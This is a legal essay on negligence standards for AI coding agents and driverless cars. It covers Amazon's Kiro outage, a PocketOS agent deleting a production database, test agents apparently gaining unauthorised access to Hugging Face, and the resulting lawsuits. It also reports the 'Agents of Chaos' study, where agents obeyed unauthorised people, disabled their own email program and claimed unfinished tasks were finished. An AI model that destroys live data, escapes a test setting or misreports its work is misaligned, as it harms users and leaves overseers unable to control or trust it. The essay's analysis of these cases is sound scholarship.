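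Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any other developer tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem.

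Blaming misconfigured access may protect Kiro's reputation, but it would not help Amazon defend against a negligence claim. Amazon was the operator, and the people who misconfigured the access presumably worked for it. An operator that blames excessive access has identified a precaution it missed. If it blamed the agent instead, it would have to explain why it trusted the agent.

Amazon's comparison with manual work is partly right because a person with the same permissions could also have deleted the system. But companies give experienced engineers broad access because they trust those engineers to use it with restraint. A careful engineer would seldom delete a live system to fix a fault without telling a colleague. An operator that gives an agent the same permissions needs a separate reason to expect the same restraint.

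Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. If Amazon's account is accurate, almost nobody lost anything, so there would be little to claim in damages. But the interruption gave Amazon notice of the danger, and a court would judge a later interruption against what the company learned in December.

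### An outdated wiki

A second dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times, in March 2026, concerned outages on Amazon's shopping website. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that no AI-written code was involved. According to the newspaper's account, as given in Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting about those incidents. The newspaper also reported that a senior manager planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get senior approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having any such requirement.

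The incident matters to anyone planning a migration, even if Amazon's account of it is correct. When a company moves its data, its documents still describe the old arrangement until someone rewrites them. Suppose an engineer at the dental software company wrote on Thursday that the old server holds the live bookings. On Saturday that page might mislead both the coding agent and the colleague who reviews the agent's plan.

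At Amazon, a person stood between the AI tool and the system, but the mistake still got through. A review won't add much protection during a migration unless the reviewer checks the live system instead of the documents the agent used. The company can also list the affected pages before the move and put a warning on each, which might take an afternoon.

### Test systems that turned out to be open

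In 2026 several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed that agents they were evaluating had gained unauthorised access to outside systems (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

A company has to check that a test setting is closed before treating it as closed. This check matters more than it does for ordinary staging because developers often run these tests to find out whether a model will do something harmful. If it might, the limits of the test setting are the main protection for everyone outside it. Engineers add tools and connections to test systems, so someone other than the people who built the setting should check it again after each change. Someone should also watch while the test runs.

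California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI filed on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

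An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). In a negligence case, that reply would be only a partial defence, and it could hurt OpenAI if the other companies had identified the problem before July. But Business Today reports that Anthropic and Google made similar disclosures after OpenAI did, so those disclosures are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known beforehand. The alleged warning signs inside OpenAI would be much stronger evidence if the state can prove them.

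OpenAI has since promised stronger controls on its agents and "more isolated" test environments (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). California wants payment for the alleged violations and a court order requiring safe testing (Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). The state is suing under consumer protection law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the general public, so a ruling might never decide what reasonable care required.

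Two other suits come from advocacy groups. LASST is suing OpenAI under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, and says it can sue because it spent staff time and resources dealing with the incident. Hugging Face is not a party to that case. A coalition that includes the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen wants a court to block model development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI. The coalition alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. All three suits date from autumn 2026, and their claims are still allegations.

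### What experiments can measure

These incidents don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody has published the number of times Cursor hit a login error in staging and stopped. Experiments can supply some of this evidence, because researchers can observe an agent's successes as well as its failures.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents, two running Claude Opus 4.6 and four running Kimi K2.5, an open model. Each agent had its own virtual computer, long-term memory, an email account and access to a chat server. The team did not restrict which tools the agents could use, and let them change their own instructions. It encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents.

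The paper describes 11 cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used computing resources without limit. In one case, an agent that was supposed to keep something confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program and did not properly check whether the sensitive information was gone. Like the agent at PocketOS, it lacked an ordinary way to finish its task and took a drastic step instead.

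Several agents also reported finishing a task when the system's state showed they had not. An operator should therefore check the database itself after a risky run rather than treat the agent's report as proof. The paper also includes failed attempts to mislead the agents.

These findings show that such failures can happen with capable models and realistic tools. They do not give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not count comparable attempts. The agents also had far more freedom than official advice recommends, so a more cautious operator could expect fewer problems. An operator that grants the same permissions now has a published list of what can go wrong.

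The study's setting was unstable. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the team upgraded the agents' software on 10 February, partway through the experiment. But the researchers did not set out to compare settled and changing conditions, so their results cannot show whether instability made the agents behave worse.

A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks in two copies of a system, one left unchanged and one in which a table moves or a tool stops working partway through the task. Suppose the true rates of serious error are 1 in 10,000 runs in the unchanged copy and 1 in 1,000 in the changing one. With 10,000 runs in each, there would be about 1 error in the first and 10 in the second. If the change made no difference, a split of 11 errors at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 runs in each, there would be about one error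 in total, and researchers would learn almost nothing about the difference.

The dental software company is unlikely to make 20,000 test runs for one weekend's work, though the developer of its agent could, and could publish the results. A much smaller test on Friday evening, using a copy of the half-moved database, could still find a serious weakness. If two nearly identical table names mislead the agent in 1 run in 10, 30 independent runs have about a 96 per cent chance of producing the mistake at least once. Car companies can use simulators in a similar way, but a copied database is usually much closer to the original than a simulated road is to a real one.

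A test copy of a system omits anything its builders didn't think to include. The accident at PocketOS depended on a forgotten token in an unrelated file. If engineers had tested the agent on a copy without that file, it might have hit the same login error, found no way to delete anything and passed the test.

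## Whose conduct sets the standard: a person, a machine or a design

Suppose the coding agent deletes the bookings table on Saturday afternoon. A careful engineer would have opened the table first and seen next month's appointments, so the agent was careless by that measure. But engineers sometimes delete the wrong table too, and the agent may do it less often. Its design would also be at fault if it gave the agent no way to stop and ask for approval. However good the agent was, the company may have been careless to leave it running during the move.

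These judgments use different comparators. A comparator is the person, machine or design against which a court judges someone's conduct. Comparators often lead to the same verdict in a stable system, but they can lead to opposite verdicts in an unstable one.

### A reasonable operator

Negligence law usually compares whoever made the decision with a reasonable person in the same position. If the defendant is a professional, English courts ask whether a reasonable body of that profession would have acted the same way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, by Lavy and colleagues, applies this test to AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce's position in the final statement barely changed from the consultation draft released early in the year. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted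 the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that courts will probably judge professionals who use AI by looking at industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the professional chose and tested the model. A professional is likely to be in breach if they don't investigate a new system, especially one from an untested provider, or don't oversee what it produces. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that a professional who doesn't understand a tool well enough may be unable to show reasonable care in using it. The taskforce also thinks a professional can be negligent for not using AI, for example when a radiologist misses a cancer that an AI system could have detected.

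This comparator works well when conditions change because the reasonable company is in the same position as the real one, including having a half-moved database. The radiologist example is relevant here too, because comparing hundreds of tables across two servers is tedious work that people do badly, and it might be careless not to use an agent for it. That agent would only need permission to read the tables, not to delete them.

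The taskforce's view of oversight is harder to apply to autonomous agents. A radiologist can check an AI system's reading of each scan, but nobody approves each step an autonomous agent takes. If reasonable care required such approval, every operator of an agent would be negligent. Oversight therefore has to take other forms, such as having a person approve deletions, limiting which passwords the agent can use and keeping someone available who can stop it.

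In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without some means of limiting and revoking its authority. They are promoting a technical system for doing this, so they have an interest in calling it essential, but their argument doesn't depend on that system. For the coding agent, the company could start by issuing a password that expires on Friday evening.

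There is also no profession of running coding agents on partly migrated databases. Radiologists share years of training, so an expert witness can describe what a competent radiologist would do. An expert on coding agents might have to rely on a few months' experience with a model that the developer has since replaced.

### What other operators do

Without an established profession to set the standard, a court will probably ask what other companies do. Industry custom is useful evidence of what is practical, but it rarely decides a case. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American decisions and found that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive. Failing to comply is also rarely enough on its own to lose the case.

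The classic decision on the limits of custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another barge case decided by Learned Hand. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed weather forecasts that would have led a careful master to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them, because a reliable set cost little and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

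Tug owners' practice on radio was mixed. One line equipped its tugs and some crews brought their own sets, although the decision is often quoted as if every owner had gone without. Companies that run agents today are probably in a similar position. Some keep live passwords away from their agents and some don't, so neither group can claim that its practice is the settled custom.

The tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* lacked working radios, which could have warned them of changing weather. The road authority's list of closures would similarly warn the driverless car of changing road conditions, and the car's operator could not defend itself merely by showing that other fleets ignored the list too. A claimant would still have to show that the list was reliable and cheap to use.

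Custom is also weakest where conditions are new, because it takes repeated experience to form. Hurwitz and Lu similarly argue that courts are unlikely to treat compliance with written AI standards as a safe harbour, because organisations are publishing the standards before anyone has much experience of accidents.

### A careful and competent driver

For driverless cars, the obvious comparison is with a human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and they should make the roads safer. The government gathered evidence for the statement in the summer of 2025 and planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Until the principles take effect, cars cannot pass or fail the "careful and competent" standard,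 which is an aim for ministers.

A careful and competent driver sets a stricter standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The closed ramp is an easy case because a careful driver who saw a closure sign, a row of cones and three workers would not drive through the gap.

Which human the system is compared with still matters in less obvious cases. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses the Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. A careful driver would have slowed down before any child ran out, because of the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children in plain view, though the crash may look unavoidable if only reaction times are compared. Such caution is especially valuable in an unstable setting, where a driver can often see that something is wrong before knowing what it is.

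The standard of a human driver is too lenient in one respect. Nobody expects a commuter to check the road authority's website before every exit, but a fleet operator could easily check it for all of its cars. The operator can also learn from each car's mistakes. British law on careless driving already partly accounts for this, because courts consider both what a driver should have known and what the driver actually knew. If courts treated a fleet as one driver, they would take into account anything one car had recorded about a closure when judging how the next car to arrive was driven.

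### The average of people and machines

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis 2025) argues that human conduct sets too low a bar for AI, which can and should do better than people at many tasks. Comparing an AI system only with other AI systems often fails too, because there may be too few of them. The paper therefore proposes comparing it with both people and other AI systems. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) explains that the benchmark under this proposal is the "weighted average of harm" from everyone who does the task, and an AI system that does less harm than that counts as reasonable.

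Suppose people drive half of all miles and crash once per million miles. One make of driverless car covers 40 per cent of the miles and crashes 0.2 times per million, and another covers 10 per cent and crashes 0.7 times per million. The weighted average is 0.65, so the second make fails although it is safer than people, because the first make lowers the average. If there were only one make on the road, the average would lie between its crash rate and that of people, so it would pass whenever it was safer than people.

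The proposal has advantages. A court doesn't need to understand why a neural network made a mistake, and companies have a reason to release systems that reduce harm overall. The standard also becomes stricter as AI improves. But an overall average can hide a serious danger in a small part of the work.

In another invented example, people crash once per million miles everywhere. A machine crashes 0.5 times per million miles on ordinary roads and 5 times per million miles in work zones, which make up 1 per cent of its miles. The table shows the crashes over 100 million miles.

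| | People drive | The machine drives | The machine drives, but people take over in work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads (99 million miles) | 99 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Work zones (1 million miles) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 54.5 | 50.5 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 0.545 | 0.505 |

The machine easily passes, although in work zones, where its operator knows it has trouble, it is five times as dangerous as people. It would still pass if it were 50 times as dangerous there. Keeping it out of work zones would prevent four more crashes, but the operator would have no legal reason to do so, because the machine already meets the standard. Under the marginal version of the Hand formula, the operator would have to keep it out if doing so cost less than the harm from those crashes.

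In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis agreed that there would be no liability if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided that the AI caused fewer accidents than the current baseline.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reject that result. They point out that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and argue that a computer driver's good record should not excuse negligent driving in a particular case. They also object to shifting risk from one group to another, and mention road workers among those who might suffer. In the example, motorists on ordinary roads get nearly all the benefit, while people in work zones face five times the danger.

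Diamantis could reply that his test compares actors engaged in the "same type of conduct", and that driving through a work zone is a separate type. If a court agreed, the machine would fail by 5 to 1. This is a good reply, but defining the conduct more narrowly leaves less data. By the rule of thumb for clean records, the machine would need 3 million crash-free miles in work zones to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than people there, and it would have to drive 300 million miles in all to collect them. Even a machine twice as safe as people in work zones would have about a 78 per cent chance of crashing at least once in those 3 million miles.

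A court could divide the task further, into work zones at night, then in rain, then on exit ramps. If one work-zone mile in ten is at night, accumulating 3 million nighttime work-zone miles would take 3 billion miles of driving. The operator will probably have changed the software several times by then, and Koopman and Widen note that miles driven under different versions are difficult to combine.

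The human side of the comparison needs the same detail. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania varies by about a factor of five between the safest and most dangerous types of road. Cars also differ in their safety equipment. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated vehicles have 10 per cent fewer deaths than the human fleet only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, while the computer driver itself makes each car more dangerous.

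It takes fewer miles to show that a machine is bad than to show that it is good. In the example, the machine would have about five crashes in its first million work-zone miles. If it were as safe as people, five or more would happen by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time. But that evidence would consist of crashes, and an operator could learn sooner by counting less serious events, such as entries into closed lanes. Diamantis's test measures harm, so Waymo's closed-lane entries would count under it only if someone got hurt.

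Averages are also unreliable when one change affects many machines at once. Koopman and Widen give the example of a power cut that disables traffic signals and confuses hundreds of cars. The fleet could have had an excellent average until then. The same could happen to a company that runs 200 copies of a coding agent if they all rely on one outdated page about which server is live.

The average-harm test can hardly be applied to the database move itself, because nobody seems to publish how often engineers destroy live data during a migration, and a court would have to guess that rate.

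### A design that stops and asks

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes looking at how the developer built the agent instead of how often it causes harm. When two people work on something together, each adjusts to the other and neither expects the other to change the plan without asking. An agent can seem to cooperate this way while only following its own sequence of steps. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, developers would have to build the habits of real cooperation into the system through four features.

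- *Constraint verification* means that the agent must describe a high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, have legal consequences or involve significant money. Yao cites a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.
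- *Epistemic transparency* means showing how certain the agent is and where its information came from, so that a person can judge whether to rely on it. The coding agent would have to tell the engineer that it thinks the table is unused because no program has read it since Friday.
- *Runtime grounding* means checking during a long task that the agent is still doing what the user wanted. The developer could make permissions expire, limit the number of actions or have a separate program evaluate the agent's progress.
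- *Forensic logging* means keeping tamper-evident records of instructions, actions, approvals and permissions. If the records are missing, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against the company that controlled them.

A court can check whether a system has these features without assessing its neural network. Some products already have part of what Yao wants. He notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can require approval before running commands, although he doubts that their checks always cover actions with serious legal or financial effects.

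Confirmation works only if the system recognises a dangerous action. The agent at PocketOS apparently guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, so it might not have classed the command as high-risk. A developer can avoid this by requiring confirmation for every delete command, whatever the agent expects it to do. But engineers who see such requests all day may start approving them without reading, and Yao accepts that this effect still needs to be tested. Confirmation is even less suitable for a car approaching a closed ramp at speed. The car has to slow down first, and the person it asks may be wrong, like the remote assistant in Austin who did not recognise an active school bus.

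Runtime grounding, as Yao proposes it, would mainly check the agent's actions against the user's goals, so it could miss changes in the environment. On Saturday the engineer's goal was the same as before, but the database had changed. The agent could pass every check that it was still trying to clear the backup error and then delete the only copy of the bookings. In changing environments, the system would also have to check facts about the setting, such as which server is live and whether a backup exists.

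### Judging the agent or judging the operator

Only the reasonable-operator test, with custom as evidence, directly assesses the decision to use an agent at a particular place and time. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, describes negligence as the backstop when someone improperly deploys a system that otherwise works. The careful-driver test assesses how the agent behaved, and Diamantis's test assesses its record. Yao's standard is mainly for developers, though he holds operators responsible for some choices. For example, a company that knowingly switches off confirmations may share the blame for what follows.

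Finding that an agent behaved badly doesn't by itself make anyone liable. English law does not treat an AI system like an employee, so some other rule has to make a company responsible for what the agent does. Diamantis would hold the company that released the AI liable, and Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer responsible for a computer driver's negligence. Britain's Act requires every authorised vehicle to have a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and provides for separate licensing of companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board.

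The connection is simple for Waymo, which builds and runs its own cars, but much harder for the dental software company and the AI firm that supplied its agent. Pinsent Masons reads the UK taskforce's statement to mean that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty for uses they could not foresee. In such cases, the company that built the model into a product or the company that deployed it is more likely to face the claim.

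The other comparators can still provide evidence about the operator. A low average error rate would support the software company's decision in March to adopt the agent. If the company knew the agent could delete tables without confirmation, it had a reason to withdraw that permission before the move. If the agent had already made mistakes that no careful engineer would make, the company knew which mistakes to guard against.

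None of this evidence settles whether the operator took reasonable care. A company can safely run an agent with a poor record on a disposable copy of its database if the agent has no working passwords for anything else. A company that gives the best agent on the market full access to both servers on the Saturday of the move takes a much greater risk.

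## Whether law can fix the standard in advance

Courts make these comparisons after someone has suffered harm, but the dental software company needs to know on Friday what reasonable care will require on Saturday. A court or legislature could try to tell it by fixing a rule in advance. The US Supreme Court tried this for drivers at railway crossings in 1927 and had mostly given up within seven years.

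### Stop, get out and look

Nathan Goodman was driving a truck over a railroad crossing in daylight when a train travelling at 60 miles an hour or more hit and killed him. His widow argued that he had no practical view past a building 243 feet up the line until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. At 60 miles an hour, a train covers 243 feet in less than three seconds. A jury found for her, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle. He accepted that juries generally decide what due care requires, but thought that a clear standard should be "laid down once for all by the Courts".

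The rule was harsh because, at the time, a claimant's own carelessness usually defeated the whole claim. A driver who had stayed in his seat could lose before a jury considered the case, as John Pokora did at first. Pokora was crossing four tracks in Springfield, Illinois, where boxcars on the first track blocked his view of the main line. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove into the path of a passenger train.

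In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo explained why getting out to look might not have helped. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so it could appear while the driver was walking back to his truck. If Pokora had left the truck on the first track, a locomotive might have pushed the boxcars into it. If he had left it by the kerb, he would have had further to walk, and what he saw could have been out of date by the time he drove off.

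Cardozo thought Goodman had rightly lost, because he had 18 feet in which he could plainly have seen the train. But Cardozo limited Holmes's rule and sent Pokora's case back for a jury to decide. He still let courts set a fixed rule where breaking it was so obviously careless that no reasonable person could disagree, but such rules had to come from common experience. He thought it unfair to judge people in extraordinary situations by "tests or regulations that are fitting for the commonplace or normal".

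A modern version of Holmes's rule would require an agent to stop and ask when in doubt. That works well for a coding agent about to delete a table. But a car that stops in a fast lane because it can't interpret the traffic cones may cause a collision, and an agent that stops halfway through copying a table may leave the clinics' records split between two servers. Lawmakers who require agents to stop therefore need to know what stopping does in every setting the law covers.

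Some courts tried to keep a fixed rule and add an exception. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Scott v. St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company* (1906), failing to look and listen for trains generally counted as negligence in itself, but the question went to a jury if an ordinarily prudent person might not have expected a train at that moment. This approach works as long as exceptional circumstances are rare, but an AI agent working in a database that is partway through a migration might face them for a whole weekend.

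### When a rule is worth writing

Lawyers call Holmes's instruction a rule because people can know its content before they act, whereas reasonable care is a standard because a court supplies much of its content afterwards. According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a rule usually costs more to create, since someone has to work out the right precaution beforehand. A standard usually costs more to use, since each person has to work out what it requires, and a court has to do so again if there is a dispute.

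The better choice therefore depends largely on how often the same question comes up. Suppose a good rule about one kind of hazard costs $200,000 to write and $50 to apply each time, while working out what a standard requires costs $500 each time. The rule becomes cheaper once the hazard has come up 445 times. The table compares 2,000 similar events with 2,000 varied ones.

| | One kind of hazard, 2,000 times | 100 kinds of hazard, 20 times each |
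|---|---|---|
| Cost of using a standard | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of writing and using rules | $300,000 | $20.1 million |

A single company rarely moves a database, but thousands of companies do, and the count of how often the hazard comes up should include everyone the rule would cover. The count restarts whenever the rule becomes obsolete. If agents change so fast that lawmakers must rewrite the rule every year, the hazard has to come up 445 times a year to justify writing it.

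Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule, if they can easily find out what it requires, than with a standard whose requirements a court will decide later. A jury might eventually identify the ideal precaution for the weekend of the move, but the company would already have lost the bookings if it guessed wrong on Saturday.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, so a rule set in advance can still be detailed. On French motorways, for example, the speed limit falls from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour in rain, and drivers know beforehand exactly how much lower it will be. Some engineers have tried to write a driverless car's whole duty of care as formulas of this kind.

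On this reasoning, some hazards of the database move are better suited to legislation than others. Untested backups and passwords that open everything are common problems with much the same solution everywhere, so a legislature could sensibly write rules about them. The hazard of two tables with nearly the same name, one of which became the only complete copy on Friday, is too specific to this move for a legislature to write a rule about it.

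### Instructions written by machines

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for each possible situation. Someone facing a legal choice would receive the command that applied, which Casey and Niblett call a "micro-directive".

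The driverless car, for example, might receive an instruction not to use the closed exit before 5 a.m. and to pass it at no more than 40 miles an hour. The proposal suits fleets and software agents better than human drivers, because a machine can follow a new command every second. It would also solve the cost problem in the table. If a machine could write a good rule for a dollar, rules for a hundred kinds of hazard would cost only a hundred dollars.

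Much of the effort of making a rule, however, goes into finding out which precaution works. The hypothetical car fleet made 100,000 safe exits but passed road works on only 50 of them, so a machine choosing a safe speed for road works would have little else to learn from. Cardozo's warning about rules with no background of experience also applies to rules that a machine writes.

The commands could also be out of date. If the road authority posted the ramp closure at noon but the system didn't collect the notice until midnight, the system would still direct every car onto the closed ramp at dusk. If obeying a command always counted as reasonable care, the operator would have no legal reason to let its cars override commands that conflict with their camera data. An injured road worker might then have nobody to sue except the government.

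Lawmakers who fixed the standard in advance would also have to decide how much delay is worth a given reduction in road workers' risk, a decision the word "reasonable" lets them avoid. A machine cannot choose a speed past the workers until someone has made that decision. HSE's rule-of-thumb multiples for such decisions range from 2 to 10, and a legislature that had to pick one publicly might never agree.

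A modest version of Casey and Niblett's proposal would avoid most of these problems. The road authority could publish closures in a form that cars can read automatically, and the law could require operators to keep their cars off every listed ramp. A person would already have made the difficult judgment that the ramp should close. The operator would still owe reasonable care at closures missing from the list.

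### After every rainstorm

American regulators have combined a rule with human judgment in a simpler way since 1989. A trench that was safe in the morning can become unsafe when rain loosens its sides. Under OSHA's *Specific Excavation Requirements*, a competent person must inspect an excavation every day before work starts, as needed during the shift, and after every rainstorm or "other hazard increasing occurrence". If that person finds signs of a possible cave-in or another hazardous condition, exposed workers must leave the area until precautions have made it safe.

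The rule combines a trigger (an event that calls for a precaution), a qualified person to judge the danger, a duty to inspect, and a power to stop work. An equivalent rule for the database move might look like this.

| Part | Excavation | Database move |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The start of work, a rainstorm, or anything else that increases the hazard | The start of a run, a table moving to another server, a failed backup, or an unexpected login error |
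| Qualified judge | Someone who can recognise the hazards and has authority to correct them | An engineer who knows which server is live and can change the agent's permissions |
| Duty | Inspect the excavation, its surroundings and the protective systems | Inspect the live tables and the backup, and not just the documents describing them |
| Power to stop | Remove workers from the danger | Suspend the agent's access until someone has fixed the problem |

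The people who wrote the excavation rule knew that rain makes trenches more dangerous. They didn't need to know the soil in any particular trench, because they left that judgment to someone who could see it. After an accident, it is also much easier to find out whether it rained and whether anyone inspected the trench than to decide whether the company was careful in general.

The inspector needs authority as well as knowledge. OSHA's *Compliance Directive for the Excavation Standard, 29 CFR 1926, Subpart P* (2021) gives the example of a backhoe operator who has the knowledge required of a competent person but doesn't qualify as one because the operator lacks authority to have hazards corrected promptly. An engineer who had to call a manager before pausing the coding agent wouldn't qualify either. The directive also keeps the power to stop work fairly narrow, since only workers near the new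 hazard have to leave a large excavation. Similarly, the software company could block the agent from the half-moved tables and let it continue elsewhere.

Companies can disagree with OSHA about what counts as a "hazard increasing occurrence". The directive gives snowstorms, windstorms, thaws and earthquakes as examples, and tells companies to inspect when they see cracks, seepage or bulging. A closed list would be clearer, but it would miss any hazard OSHA had not thought of. Even with the open list, a company still only has to decide whether something has made the trench more dangerous, which is a narrower question than what reasonable care requires.

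Other construction rules work similarly. North Carolina's workplace regulator lists inspections of jacks after a shock (NC Department of Labor, 2021). When an inspection finds certain defects in a crane, the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *1926.1412 Inspections* requires a competent person to decide immediately whether they are a safety hazard. If they are, the crane stays out of service until someone corrects them.

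OSHA also lets companies choose between a cautious default and a precaution suited to the site. A company can dig a trench up to 20 feet deep without testing the soil if it slopes the sides at no more than 34 degrees. Steeper sides need less digging, but to use them the company has to classify the soil or follow another approved method. A law on agents could similarly forbid companies from giving an agent delete access during a migration, but allow it if they had tested a backup. Companies that didn't want to investigate would still have the safe option of withholding delete access.

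Even these rules leave some decisions to judgment. OSHA forbids work in an excavation where water is collecting unless the employer has taken adequate precautions, which it says vary with each situation. Under its directive, employers also don't have to keep written records of daily inspections. An OSHA inspector may therefore have to rely on interviews and on visible signs that nobody inspected the excavation. A rule for agents should require a record, because a deleted database table leaves less visible evidence than a cracked trench wall.

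The biggest difference between trenches and agents is speed. A site manager can keep workers out of a trench until the rain stops and someone has inspected it. The agent at PocketOS destroyed a production database in nine seconds, so nobody could have inspected it after its login error and before the deletion unless the error had automatically paused it. A trigger for inspection would have to stop the software before calling an engineer.

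### What current AI laws and guidance require

A legal phrase can't decide a case if two honest people who agree on everything that happened could still disagree about whether the company complied. Much of the legal wording on AI has this problem and leaves that question to the courts.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them, with oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

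None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys that have their own EU safety rules.

"Commensurate" means that more danger calls for more oversight, a principle Learned Hand applied to barge owners in 1947, but it doesn't specify how much. "Authority" could decide a case because a court can find out whether the person overseeing the system had the power to stop it. The duty to suspend use is also fairly definite, although the two sides could disagree about when the deployer had reason to see a risk. Article 14 envisages a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". This wording avoids the mistake in Holmes's rule because it takes account of the danger that stopping can create.

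These articles would probably not cover the dental software company, because a coding agent that maintains a booking database is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act also leaves driverless cars largely to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

Singapore's IMDA published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agent. Requiring approval for irreversible actions could have saved the bookings table. The word "irreversible" is useful because engineers can usually test whether they can undo an action. But the framework also calls for "meaningful" accountability, so operators must judge how much is enough. It creates no legal duty, though a court could use it as evidence of what a careful operator would do.

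Colorado came closest to putting "reasonable care" into a general AI statute. Its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required companies to use reasonable care to avoid one kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists the duty of care among the obligations it removed. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

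Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people in seven areas, including employment, housing and healthcare. A tool meets that test if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). People will argue about that wording, but the duties that follow are much more precise, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) shows.

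- A company has to tell people before it uses such a tool in a decision about them.
- After a refusal or another adverse outcome, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it.
- The person affected can ask for review by a trained individual with "actual authority to override" the tool.
- The company has to keep its records for at least three years.

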